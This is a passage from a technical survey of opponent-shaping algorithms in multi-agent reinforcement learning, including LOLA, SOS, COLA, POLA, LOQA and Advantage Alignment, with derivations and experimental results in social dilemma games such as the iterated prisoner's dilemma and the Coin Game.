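The example also shows that a look-ahead rate η can be high enough to start reciprocity but too low to sustain it. The total gradient for r is γ[2η(2 - γr) - y], which shrinks as agent 2 becomes more cooperative, because reciprocating then lowers agent 1's payoff more often. If agent 2 nearly always cooperates, agent 1 needs a look-ahead rate of about 1/3 to hold r at 0.52 and about 0.48 to raise it to 1. With η = 0.25, agent 1 would begin to reciprocate, but r would then fall back below the level that keeps agent 2 cooperating.

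Restoring the dropped term would add γη(1 - 2γr) to the gradient for r. At r = 0 this is 0.96η, which lowers the threshold for η from 0.125 to 0.1. The threshold falls because agent 1 expects agent 2 to defect more after its next learning step, and so expects to lose less by rewarding cooperation. Once r passes 0.52, the term becomes negative and discourages reciprocity.

LookAhead, by contrast, never learns to reciprocate here. It treats agent 2's predicted rate of cooperation as fixed, so its gradient for r is -γ times that rate, which cannot be positive. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes LookAhead as leading to unconditional defection. To learn reciprocity, an agent that predicts its opponent's next policy must therefore also account for its own influence on that policy.

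### What the term does in a single round

If the game in the example lasts only one round, γ is 0 and the LOLA term vanishes. If agents 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities x and y, agent 2's return is -2 + 2x - y. Its gradient with respect to y is -1 for every x, so agent 1 cannot change agent 2's learning step, and LOLA reduces to naive learning. Both agents learn to defect, which is the right answer in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

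This exact cancellation depends on the payoffs. The second derivative in any one-round game with two actions is R + P - S - T, which is 0 for the prisoner's dilemmas described so far, 2 for the earlier Stag Hunt example and -2 for Chicken. In both of these last two games, agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates, so the LOLA term pushes agent 1 towards cooperation in Stag Hunt and towards defection in Chicken, where defecting teaches agent 2 to cooperate. LOLA therefore has no general bias towards cooperation, but favours whatever behaviour makes agent 2's next learning step more profitable for agent 1.

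Matching pennies shows a third effect. Let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads in a single round, with player 1 winning if the coins match. Then V₁ = (2x - 1)(2y - 1) and V₂ = -V₁. Player 1's naive gradient is 2(2y - 1), which moves it towards whichever side player 2 favours, while player 2 moves away from the side player 1 favours, so x and y circle the equilibrium without settling. The LOLA term for player 1 is -8η(2x - 1), which pulls x back towards 1/2, and player 2's term does the same for y. Foerster and colleagues interpret their results in the repeated game similarly: a player who moves away from the equilibrium to exploit its opponent gains now, but becomes easier to exploit after the opponent's next step.

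### Estimating the update from sampled play

In the memory-one IPD, a computer can calculate every term of the LOLA rule. The two policies together fix the probability of moving from each of the four outcomes (CC, CD, DC and DD) to each of the others. Put these probabilities in a matrix M, with one row for each current outcome, and put the opening probabilities of the four outcomes in a vector p₀. Agent 1's expected return is then

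V₁ = p₀ᵀ (I - γM)⁻¹ (-1, -3, 0, -2)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the last vector lists agent 1's payoffs. Agent 2's return has the same form, with the payoffs -1, 0, -3 and -2. Standard software can differentiate these expressions as often as the rule requires.

In larger games the agent has to estimate the derivatives from sampled episodes. The estimates use the gradient of an action's log-probability, which points in the direction that makes the action more likely. An ordinary policy-gradient learner weights this gradient by the return that followed the action.

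For the second-order term, Foerster and colleagues apply the same idea to both agents at once. Let w(t) be agent 2's reward at step t, and let G₁(t) be the sum of agent 1's log-probability gradients for all its actions up to and including step t. Define G₂(t) in the same way for agent 2. Then

∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[ Σₜ γ^t w(t) G₁(t) G₂(t)ᵀ ],

where E stands for the average over episodes. The formula relies on the two agents choosing their actions independently, given what each observes. To see how it detects reciprocity, take the parameter that makes agent 1 cooperate after agent 2 cooperates, and a parameter that makes agent 2 cooperate. Agent 2 tends to earn more when both of these kinds of action occur together than their separate effects would suggest. The estimate for this pair of parameters is therefore positive on average, and agent 1 learns that reciprocating would turn agent 2's gradient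 towards cooperation.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because the formula multiplies two sums that both grow more variable as an episode gets longer. Foerster and colleagues therefore used batches of 4,000 episodes and updated the policies only between batches. They also trained a second network to predict returns, and subtracted its predictions to reduce the noise. OpenAI lists the need for large batches and complete episodes as a drawback, since it makes the method require a lot of memory and computation.

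*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) reduced this burden with an estimator that ordinary software can differentiate repeatedly without losing terms. The estimator multiplies each reward by a factor that always equals 1, but whose derivative contains the log-probability gradients of every action that could have influenced that reward. With DiCE, a LOLA agent can simulate one or more of its opponent's learning steps and differentiate its own return through all of them, without using the Taylor expansion or dropping a term. In five runs of the IPD with batches of only 64 episodes, this version learned to cooperate, while the original LOLA did not learn stably.

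### Replacing the opponent's parameters with a model

All the versions so far require agent 1 to know θ₂. An opponent with conflicting interests has little reason to reveal its parameters, so Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them from behaviour. Agent 1 watches what agent 2 does in each situation and looks for the parameters under which those actions are most probable:

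θ̂₂ = the θ₂ that maximises Σₜ log π₂(aₜ | sₜ; θ₂),

where π₂ is agent 2's policy, aₜ its action and sₜ the situation at step t. Agent 1 then puts θ̂₂ in place of θ₂ throughout the LOLA rule. Because agent 2 keeps learning, agent 1 keeps refitting the model to the most recent games.

Even a model that predicts behaviour perfectly will not usually recover the opponent's parameters. For example, swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the behaviour. Two networks that behave identically can also learn differently, so a good model of agent 2's behaviour may still predict its next learning step poorly.

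Opponent modelling removes only one of LOLA's information requirements. The estimator still uses agent 2's rewards, and the fitted model assumes a particular kind of policy. OpenAI left inferring the opponent's rewards and network architecture to future work. Other researchers have since developed methods that do not need the opponent's parameters at all.

### Early results in two repeated games

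Foerster and colleagues compared pairs of LOLA agents with pairs of naive learners in the IPD and in iterated matching pennies. All the agents had memory-one policies. For each combination of method and game, they did 50 runs with exact gradients and 50 with sampled ones. They set γ to 0.9 in matching pennies because learning was more stable there with a shorter horizon.

| Measure | Naive, exact | LOLA, exact | Naive, sampled | LOLA, sampled |
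|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD: average reward per round | -1.98 | -1.06 | -1.98 | -1.17 |
| IPD: tit-for-tat | 20.8% | 81.0% | 20.0% | 66.4% |
| Matching pennies: equilibrium play | 0% | 98.8% | 13.2% | 93.2% |
| Matching pennies: standard deviation of reward | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

In the IPD, the LOLA agents earned an average reward close to -1, the reward for full cooperation. Most learned to cooperate in the first round and after the other agent cooperated, and to defect after it defected. The average reward of LOLA pairs varied more when the gradients were estimated from samples (standard deviation 0.34) than when they were exact (0.19).

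Foerster and colleagues describe the tit-for-tat percentages as the probability that agents play tit-for-tat, but 20.8% cannot be the share of naive runs that ended with two tit-for-tat players. If about a fifth of the pairs had earned -1 per round and the rest -2, the average would have been about -1.79 instead of -1.98. The figure is more likely the share of the five situations covered by a memory-one policy in which both agents act as tit-for-tat players would. Two agents that always defect do so in only one of the five, after mutual defection, which gives exactly 20%. On this reading, 81.0% means that pairs of LOLA agents acted like tit-for-tat players in about four situations out of five. The average rewards are better evidence that they cooperated.

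Zhao and colleagues provide clearer evidence on the policies. They repeated the exact-gradient comparison in 20 runs, using the version of LOLA that differentiates directly through the opponent's step, which they generally found more consistent than the version with the Taylor expansion. With payoffs equivalent to those of the standard IPD, the agents' average probabilities of cooperating at the end of training were:

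| Situation (own move first) | Tit-for-tat | Naive learners | LOLA agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| After CC | 1 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| After CD | 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| After DC | 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| After DD | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat almost perfectly, including the cooperative opening, at every benefit-to-cost ratio tested that made the game a social dilemma, even when the benefit of cooperation was only slightly larger than its cost. Zhao and colleagues chose the learning rates that worked best and started the policies near random play. They report that, from there, LOLA always moved towards a policy of cooperating only after the opponent cooperated, provided the look-ahead rate was high enough. The worked example has the same kind of threshold. These results are for policies stored as a table of five probabilities, and LOLA was much less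 reliable when neural networks represented the same policies.

In matching pennies, every method earned an average reward of 0, but nearly all the LOLA agents' learned choices were close to the equilibrium of 50% heads, and their rewards varied far less than those of the naive learners. This suggests that LOLA does more than add a preference for cooperation.

### Does it pay to use LOLA?

Two LOLA agents do well together, but a designer also needs to know how LOLA does against other learners. Foerster and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament in which every pair of algorithms played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA, with exact gradients, faced four older algorithms:

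- a naive Q-learner;
- a Q-learner that estimates the value of joint actions;
- policy hill-climbing, which gradually shifts probability towards the action with the highest estimated value;
- WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which learns at different speeds depending on whether it is winning or losing.

LOLA earned the highest average return in the IPD. In matching pennies it ranked near the middle, but its return was too close to the best to separate them clearly. The IPD result is encouraging because LOLA gained from influencing its opponents even though none of them learns by the exact gradient step it predicts. But the opponents were simple, and none was designed to influence LOLA.

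In a second test, the researchers paired naive learners and LOLA agents with each other and with second-order LOLA agents. All of them used exact gradients. Each cell shows the average reward of the row's agent first:

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | -1.99, -1.99 | -1.54, -1.28 | -1.46, -1.46 |
| **LOLA** | -1.28, -1.54 | -1.04, -1.04 | -1.14, -1.17 |

The choice of learning rule can be treated as a game between two designers. If one designer uses a naive learner, the other raises their own reward from -1.99 to -1.28 by switching from naive learning to LOLA. If the first designer uses LOLA, the same switch raises the other's reward from -1.54 to -1.04. LOLA is therefore better in both cases, and both designers do best when both use it, so this choice, unlike the IPD itself, is not a social dilemma.

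The naive learner also benefits from meeting a LOLA agent, getting -1.54 instead of -1.99. But it gets less than the LOLA agent, and the pair gets less in total than two LOLA agents do. A LOLA agent can therefore steer a naive partner away from full defection, but the two don't cooperate fully or equally.

Second-order LOLA earns less than LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it earns -1.17 instead of -1.04, and against a naive learner it earns -1.46 instead of -1.28. One reason may be that it mispredicts a naive learner's updates, but this cannot explain its result against LOLA, whose learning rule it models correctly. Foerster and colleagues took the results as a first sign that two LOLA agents might be in equilibrium among gradient-based learning rules, so that neither would gain by switching to a higher-order one.

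That conclusion goes well beyond what a comparison of three rules in one game can support. The researchers did not claim a proof, and they noted that an adversary might exploit LOLA by searching more widely than a gradient method can. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* later described such an adversary. It is trained over many episodes of an opponent's learning and earns more against LOLA than it would from mutual cooperation.

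### The Coin Game experiment

Foerster and colleagues used the Coin Game to test whether the sampled version of LOLA could work with neural networks and with cooperation that takes several moves. The agents saw the board as an image-like grid showing where both agents and the coins were. Each policy was a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and so can remember what the other agent did. They trained three kinds of pairs ten times each: naive learners, LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters, and LOLA agents that modelled each other.

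The naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that the LOLA agents collected matched their own colour, and this fell to about 60% with opponent modelling. A pair earns 2m - 1 points per coin when a share m of the coins match, so the naive learners earned about 0 points per coin, the LOLA agents about 0.6, and the LOLA agents with opponent modelling about 0.2. Opponent modelling therefore removed about two thirds of the gain from cooperating. Foerster and colleagues attribute the loss to errors in the estimated parameters, which make the gradients noisier and less accurate on average.

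Bugs in the original program make these numbers less reliable. According to Zhao and colleagues, the program always gave the coin to the red agent when both agents reached it together, and this and other bugs make the published results impossible to reproduce. In their corrected version, LOLA agents that used DiCE quickly learned to take every coin. Zhao and colleagues also used shorter episodes and a larger network of a different type, so their result does not show how much of the original success was due to the bugs.

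## Checking the update for instability and inconsistency

LOLA can fail even when an agent computes its update exactly and knows its opponent's parameters. It can push agents away from good solutions, it mispredicts the opponent's learning step when both agents use it, and its result depends on how the agents parameterize their policies. Researchers have proposed a different fix for each problem.

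### Pushing agents away from good solutions

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* demonstrates the problem with the Tandem game. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y, where a negative force means pedalling backwards. Each tries to minimise a loss, which is a return with its sign reversed:

L₁ = (x + y)² - 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² - 2y.

The squared term penalises the riders for working against each other, and the last term rewards each for pedalling forwards. With s = x + y, each rider's own gradient is 2s - 2, so naive learners settle at s = 1, where their average loss, s² - s, is 0. The riders could do better at s = 1/2, with an average loss of -0.25, but LOLA moves them away from that point.

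At s = 1, each extra unit of force from rider 2 raises rider 1's loss by 2. Rider 1 also predicts that each extra unit of its own force will lower rider 2's next step by 2η, where η is the look-ahead rate. It therefore pushes harder to make rider 2 ease off. Under the LOLA rule derived above, rider 1's full gradient is 2s - 2 - 4ηs, which is zero at

s = 1/(1 - 2η).

With η = 0.1, the riders settle at s = 1.25, with an average loss of about 0.31. If they keep the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped, they settle at s = (1 - 2η)/(1 - 4η) = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. The researchers used this second version and measured the same average loss over 300 runs.

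Pushing harder works against a naive learner, which keeps backing off while the LOLA rider's loss keeps falling. But when both riders use LOLA, each expects the other to give way and both end up worse off. This behaviour has been called "arrogant". A lower look-ahead rate reduces the harm, but it also weakens the term that leads to reciprocity in the IPD.

The points LOLA fails to preserve here are stable fixed points. At a fixed point, every agent's own gradient is zero, so naive learners stay where they are. Stability depends on the matrix H, which contains the derivatives of each agent's own loss gradient with respect to all the agents' parameters. The fixed point is stable if vᵀHv is at least 0 for every small displacement v, meaning that the naive steps after the displacement do not carry the agents further in the same direction. In Tandem, vᵀHv = 2(v₁ + v₂)², so every point with s =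 1 is stable.

This concept rules out some poor Nash equilibria. If both players have the loss xy, the point x = y = 0 is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by moving alone. But both losses fall without limit if x and y move in opposite directions. The point is a strict saddle, a fixed point from which some small displacements grow, and a learning rule should avoid it.

### Stable Opponent Shaping and its guarantee

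LookAhead, the older method that treats the opponent's predicted step as fixed, preserves fixed points but doesn't learn to reciprocate. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) therefore starts with the LookAhead step and adds a fraction p of LOLA's shaping term. With p = 0 it is LookAhead, and with p = 1 it is LOLA with both second-order terms. At each step, SOS uses the smaller of two values of p:

- If the shaping term points against the LookAhead step, p is low enough for the term to cancel at most a chosen fraction a of that step. Otherwise p is 1.
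- If the length of the vector of own gradients is below a chosen threshold b, p is the square of that length. Otherwise p is 1.

At LOLA's resting point in Tandem, the shaping term exactly cancels the LookAhead step. With a = 0.5, SOS limits the cancellation to half of the step, so the riders move back towards s = 1, which they reached in the experiments with an average loss of 0. In the IPD, SOS learned almost the same policies as LOLA, mostly tit-for-tat, while LookAhead agents mostly defected. The researchers used a low b of 0.1 in the IPD so that SOS would not settle at a poor stable fixed point.

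The convergence guarantee covers any number of agents, provided that they all use SOS, their losses are smooth and their learning rate is small enough. Agents that start close enough to a stable fixed point converge to it. Any point the agents converge to is a fixed point of the game, and agents that start at random near a strict saddle almost never converge to it.

The guarantee applies only to agents that start near a fixed point, and it does not determine which fixed point they reach. LookAhead has the same local guarantee and still mostly defects in the IPD, so the theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation. The proof also requires H to be invertible at the fixed point. H is not invertible in Tandem because the stable fixed points form a line, so the evidence that SOS works there comes from the experiments.

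The requirement that the learning rate be small matters in practice. *COLA* proves that in a simple zero-sum game with losses xy and -xy, both LOLA and SOS move ever further from the equilibrium when the rate is above 1.

SOS also adds two settings to choose, and computing p requires every agent's gradient. An agent gives up influence near a fixed point even if its partner is a naive learner that would have given way. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), which proposes a later method, calls the corrections ad hoc.

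### Predicting the wrong opponent

When two LOLA agents learn together, each predicts that the other will take a naive step, which neither does. Researchers suspected that this inconsistency caused the arrogant behaviour in Tandem. An obvious remedy is higher-order LOLA (HOLA), which extends second-order LOLA to any order. The calculation starts with the two naive steps. Each agent then computes its best gradient step given the other's predicted step, and repeats this with the new predictions. If the steps converge, the two agents predict each other correctly.

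Higher-order LOLA updates don't always converge. In Tandem with η = 1, suppose the riders are at s = 1, where naive learners would not change their forces. LOLA makes each rider increase its force by 4, and the next two orders raise that increase to 12 and then 28. Each higher order also requires higher derivatives.

COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, looks directly for steps that predict each other. Let f₁ and f₂ be functions that take both agents' parameters and return each agent's update. They are consistent if, for all θ₁ and θ₂,

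f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = η ∇₁[V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))]

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = η ∇₂[V₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)].

The gradient in the first line includes the effect of θ₁ on f₂, so agent 1 accounts for its influence on the step agent 2 actually takes.

COLA represents f₁ and f₂ as neural networks. It samples many pairs of policy parameters and trains the networks to reduce the difference between the two sides of each equation. This training needs only second derivatives. Once the networks have converged, the agents use them to update their policies in the game.

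In Tandem, COLA's squared consistency error was below 10⁻¹³ at look-ahead rates of both 0.1 and 1. Going from LOLA to sixth-order HOLA reduced the error from 0.08 to 0.000002 at the lower rate but raised it from 128 to 131,072 at the higher one. COLA was less consistent in the IPD. At a rate of 1, its error was 1.06, compared with 381 for fourth-order HOLA, but at a rate of 0.03 it was 0.16, far above LOLA's 0.002.

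Consistency does not restore the stable fixed points, however. The researchers proved that for any look-ahead rate, no linear solution of the consistency equations preserves more than one of Tandem's infinitely many stable fixed points. The trained networks did not recover them either. Solving the equations for η = 0.1 shows how much consistency helps:

| Update rule in Tandem, η = 0.1 | x + y at rest | Average loss |
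|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, LookAhead or SOS | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA, original rule | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| LOLA, both second-order terms | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| LOLA, no Taylor expansion | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| Consistent update (the linear solution that converges) | 1.17 | 0.20 |

The consistency equations do not use the Taylor expansion, so the fairest comparison is between the last two rows. Correct predictions only halve the loss, so inconsistency makes the problem worse but is not its root cause. Each rider still has a reason to push, because each is now right that the other would ease off if pushed.

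COLA's clearest advantage is that it tolerates high look-ahead rates. In matching pennies with a rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at lower rates. In Chicken at high rates, agents trained with SOS or the Taylor version of LOLA crashed into each other, but those trained with COLA or LOLA without the Taylor expansion learned to swerve. In the IPD, every method defected at a rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, COLA learned a noisy tit-for-tat with close to the best total payoff, and HOLA diverged.

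The researchers also corrected a claim about competitive gradient descent, a 2019 method whose inventors believed it amounted to higher-order LOLA. It is actually a higher-order form of LookAhead, which is consistent with its failure to cooperate in the IPD.

COLA has to learn an update rule before the agents can start learning the game. Even in Tandem, where each player has one parameter, its networks were trained for 120,000 steps. The networks take every parameter of both policies as input, which would be a severe burden if the policies were large neural networks. COLA's predictions are also correct only if the opponent uses COLA too, so LOLA has the better model of a naive learner. Willi (2026), COLA's first author, notes in the thesis *Intelligent Interaction at Scale* that researchers have yet to combine the method with deep reinforcement learning, and that scaling such second-order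 methods "remains a significant hurdle".

### Depending on how the policy is stored

LOLA may learn different behaviour when the same policy is written with different parameters. In the earlier worked example, agent 2 cooperates with probability y, and agent 1 begins to learn reciprocity if the look-ahead rate is above 0.125. Suppose agent 2 stores z = 2y instead of y. Its gradient with respect to z is half as large, and a change in z changes y by only half as much, so a step at the same learning rate moves y a quarter as far. A look-ahead rate of 0.25 then works like one of 0.0625, which is below the threshold, and agent 1 becomes less reciprocal instead of more.

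Zhao and colleagues found equally large effects in the IPD. They gave agents memory-one policies in three forms:

- A plain table, with one parameter for each of the five situations.
- A neural network.
- A mixed table, in which raising the parameter for cooperating after being exploited also makes cooperation less likely in the other four situations. This form can still represent every policy that the plain table can.

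LOLA learned tit-for-tat with the plain table. With the mixed table, it learned a policy of cooperating only after being exploited, but both agents opened by defecting, so exploitation almost never occurred.

Proximal LOLA (POLA), their remedy, measures the size of an update by how much it changes behaviour instead of how much it changes the parameters. A policy-gradient step can be seen as the solution to a small optimisation problem: maximise a linear approximation of the return, minus a penalty for the squared distance that the parameters move. POLA uses the actual return, and a penalty on the difference D between the old and new policies' action probabilities. Agent 1's new parameters are

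θ₁′ = the θ that maximises V₁(θ, θ₂′(θ)) - β₁ D(old policy 1, policy θ),

where agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will solve the same kind of problem in reply:

θ₂′(θ) = the φ that maximises V₂(θ, φ) - β₂ D(old policy 2, policy φ).

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how strongly the penalties limit each update. The researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence for D, averaged over situations. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

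These two problems depend only on how the policies behave, not on how they are parameterised. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove that if two pairs of policies behave identically before a POLA update, they also behave identically after it. The proof assumes that each problem has a single best solution. Neural networks violate this assumption because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, but the researchers expect no practical harm because their algorithms only approximate the solution.

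The exact update is usually too expensive to compute. For the memory-one IPD, they used a version called outer POLA, in which agent 1 predicts an ordinary naive step for agent 2 but takes many small steps on its own penalised objective. The table shows the average probability of cooperating after 20 runs with payoffs equivalent to the standard ones:

| Method and form of policy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
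|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, plain table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, mixed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| POLA, plain table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| POLA, mixed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

POLA learned to reciprocate with all three forms, but the results differed because outer POLA only approximates the invariant update. With a neural network, it still cooperated 45% of the time after being exploited. Zhao and colleagues count agents as having found tit-for-tat if they cooperate after being exploited with probability below 0.65 and earn over 80% of the best joint reward, which is a loose standard. With a plain table, LOLA comes closer to tit-for-tat than POLA does.

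How well LOLA works with neural networks also depends on the payoffs. When the benefit of cooperating was four times its cost instead of twice, LOLA's networks cooperated with probability 0.97 after mutual cooperation. When the benefit was only about 1.2 times the cost, that probability was 0.03, compared with 1.00 for POLA.

A version of POLA for larger games uses the DiCE estimator. In an IPD played by recurrent networks that read the whole history, pairs of POLA agents almost always cooperated over ten runs, and they mostly defected against a partner that always defected. LOLA agents often learned to defect unconditionally. In a Coin Game on a 3×3 board, the POLA agents came close to the cooperative maximum of 1/3 reward per step, whereas the LOLA agents, which took every coin, scored around 0.

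POLA also worked when the agents had to model each other from observed actions, with slightly less cooperation in Coin Game. Invariance should matter most in this setting, since an agent cannot know how its opponent stores its policy. But a separate test in the memory-one IPD suggests that the form of the opponent model is not always critical. LOLA agents whose own policies were plain tables learned reciprocity when they modelled the opponent as a neural network, but failed when they modelled it with a mixed table. POLA succeeded with both models.

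These gains require much more computation. In the full-history IPD, each POLA update consisted of 200 steps on the agent's own objective, and each step required three batches of 2,000 simulated games, for a total of 1.2 million games per update, compared with 4,000 for LOLA. One Coin Game run took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Reusing the same games for several of the agent's own steps saves computation, but it made reciprocity much less reliable. POLA also leaves LOLA's inconsistency in place, because each agent still models its opponent as not trying to shape it. COLA and SOS still depend on how the agents store their policies.

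### What to check when a run fails

The look-ahead rate is the first thing to check. It may be too low if the agents settle into defection, and too high if their policies oscillate or their losses grow. It's worth trying a wide range of values. Zhao and colleagues tested eight, from 0.005 to 0.2, before concluding that LOLA's failure in the full-history IPD was not just a matter of tuning. If the agents settle at a disappointing point, it helps to compute each agent's own gradient there. In Tandem, each rider's gradient is 0.5 instead of 0 at LOLA's resting point of 1.25, which shows that the shaping term is keeping the riders away from a fixed point. The resting point also moves when the look-ahead rate changes.

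The next step is to check the form of the policy. If the game is small enough, tables can replace the neural networks, since LOLA reliably learns tit-for-tat with tables in the IPD. A more direct test is to apply one update to each of two networks with different weights but identical behaviour, then compare the resulting policies. Zhao and colleagues found that these policies differed greatly under LOLA and much less under outer POLA.

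If a run works with exact gradients but fails with sampled ones, the batch may be too small. A larger batch can compete for memory with another remedy, differentiating through more of the opponent's learning steps. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this memory limit is why adding still more opponent steps did not help POLA in Coin Game when it used opponent modelling. Varying the number of steps at a fixed batch size separates the effect of opponent steps from that of batch size, provided the game is small enough for both the batch and the added steps to fit in memory.

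## Steering an opponent without access to its parameters

LOLA and POLA differentiate through simulated steps of the opponent's learning. With a neural-network opponent, the gradients are noisy and each extra step takes more time and memory, because the program has to compute the steps one after another and store the intermediate results. The simulated steps may also be wrong, because modern learners often adjust the step size separately for every weight, reuse old experience and add extra terms to their objectives, as Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) point out in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*.

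In several methods published in 2024, an agent predicts which actions its opponent will come to prefer, so it doesn't need to simulate how the opponent's parameters will change. A competent opponent learns to take an action more often if it earns a higher reward, and that reward depends partly on how the agent responds.

### Influencing the opponent's action values

The value of an action, written Q, is the return a player can expect if it takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterwards. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA* (short for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness), assume that the opponent's probability of taking action b in situation s is

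π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ_b′ exp Q₂(s, b′).

The opponent therefore favours actions with higher values but sometimes takes others. These values depend on agent 1's policy, so agent 1 can change the opponent's predicted behaviour by changing its own policy.

The earlier simplified IPD shows how. Agent 2 ignores agent 1's moves, and agent 1 reciprocates with strength r. Cooperating costs agent 2 a payoff of 1 now and brings it 2γr through agent 1's next move, so

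Q₂(cooperate) - Q₂(defect) = 2γr - 1.

With γ = 0.96, the formula predicts that agent 2 will cooperate 27% of the time if r is 0 and 72% of the time if r is 1. Agent 1 can therefore detect the benefit of reciprocating without simulating a learning step. However, the prediction depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every payoff would change the two figures to 12% and 86%, although the game would be strategically the same.

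Write A₁(t) for agent 1's advantage at step t, which measures how much better the players' actions at that step are for agent 1 than what it could expect on average in that situation. LOQA's gradient is

E[ Σₜ A₁(t) ∇₁( log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ) ) ],

where aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions. The first logarithm gives the ordinary policy gradient. The second makes agent 1 change its policy so that the opponent will prefer actions that came with a high advantage for agent 1.

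To estimate how its policy affects Q₂, agent 1 determines which of its own actions after bₜ contributed to the rewards the opponent received after taking bₜ. A policy-gradient learner does the same calculation for its own return, so LOQA needs no second derivatives. A separate network supplies the values of the actions the opponent did not take. The basic algorithm uses the opponent's real value function, but agent 1 can learn its own estimate if it observes the opponent's rewards.

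In the memory-one IPD, LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat after about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Longer training could make the policy worse. Once the agents nearly always cooperated, they rarely met a defection, and they became less likely to retaliate against one.

Ten LOQA agents trained in a 3×3 Coin Game played against each other, fixed policies and agents from other methods. They averaged a reward of 0.3 per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators. Against a partner that always defected they averaged -0.05, close to POLA's -0.03. The main text gives LOQA's training time as two hours, compared with eight for POLA, but the appendix gives 15 minutes and a different discount factor, so the exact time saved is unclear.

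Larger boards make retaliation harder to discover, because an agent needs several moves to reach a coin. Aghajohari and colleagues compared three runs each of LOQA, POLA and M-FOS, a method that learns over many episodes how to influence another learner. To pass their strictest test, an agent had to earn a good return, adjusted for board size, both with a copy of itself and against an opponent that always defects. Every LOQA run passed on boards up to 6×6, and two of three passed at 7×7. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on a board larger than 3×3.

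These results are good evidence that LOQA scales better than POLA, though the margin may be overstated. POLA and M-FOS used their published settings on every board, and the strictest threshold was set high because LOQA scored so well on the large boards.

LOQA agents also trained only against themselves and their own earlier versions. Zhou and colleagues object that the experiments therefore show that LOQA can shape other LOQA agents, but leave open whether it can steer a different kind of learner. Aghajohari and colleagues themselves say the main limitation is the assumption about the opponent's behaviour. LOQA also requires a finite list of actions, because the denominator of its formula is a sum over all of them.

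### Multiplying the advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify LOQA further. They make two assumptions: each agent learns to maximise its own return, and each opponent chooses actions in proportion to exp(βQ), where β measures how strongly it responds to differences in value. If agent 1 ignores the denominator in the opponent's policy, the whole method reduces to replacing its advantage with

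A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t-k) A₁(k) ] A₂(t).

The bracket is the discounted sum of agent 1's own past advantages, and A₂(t) is the opponent's advantage at the current step. If the opponent's action at step k was good for agent 1, agent 1 benefits if that action has a high value for the opponent, so at later steps it should favour actions that benefit the opponent. If the opponent's action was bad for agent 1, A₁(k) is negative and agent 1 should do the opposite.

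To see this in numbers, suppose that both players of the standard IPD start by cooperating half the time, whatever happened before. Averaged over the other player's simultaneous move, cooperating gives a player an advantage of -0.5 and defecting gives it +0.5. A player's advantage averages +1 when its partner cooperates and -1 when its partner defects. Earlier rounds cancel out on average, so only the last one matters, with a weight of γ² ≈ 0.92. With β = 1, agent 1's modified advantages are:

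| Agent 2's last move | Agent 1's move now | Agent 1's ordinary advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (+1) | Cooperate (+1) | -0.5 | +0.92 | +0.42 |
| Cooperate (+1) | Defect (-1) | +0.5 | -0.92 | -0.42 |
| Defect (-1) | Cooperate (+1) | -0.5 | -0.92 | -1.42 |
| Defect (-1) | Defect (-1) | +0.5 | +0.92 | +1.42 |

Agent 1 becomes more likely to reward cooperation and to punish defection. Punishment is easy to learn because defecting also increases agent 1's immediate reward. Rewarding is harder to learn because the added term has to outweigh the immediate reward lost by cooperating, which here requires β above about 0.54. Designers therefore have to tune β, and Duque and colleagues used weights from 0.25 in Coin Game to 3 in a negotiation game. They also departed from the formula in their programs by averaging the past advantages without discounting them, which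 they found worked better.

Existing algorithms can use the modified advantage with little change. One version uses it in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Advantage Alignment also works with continuous actions because it no longer sums over all possible actions.

### Do LOLA and LOQA already do this?

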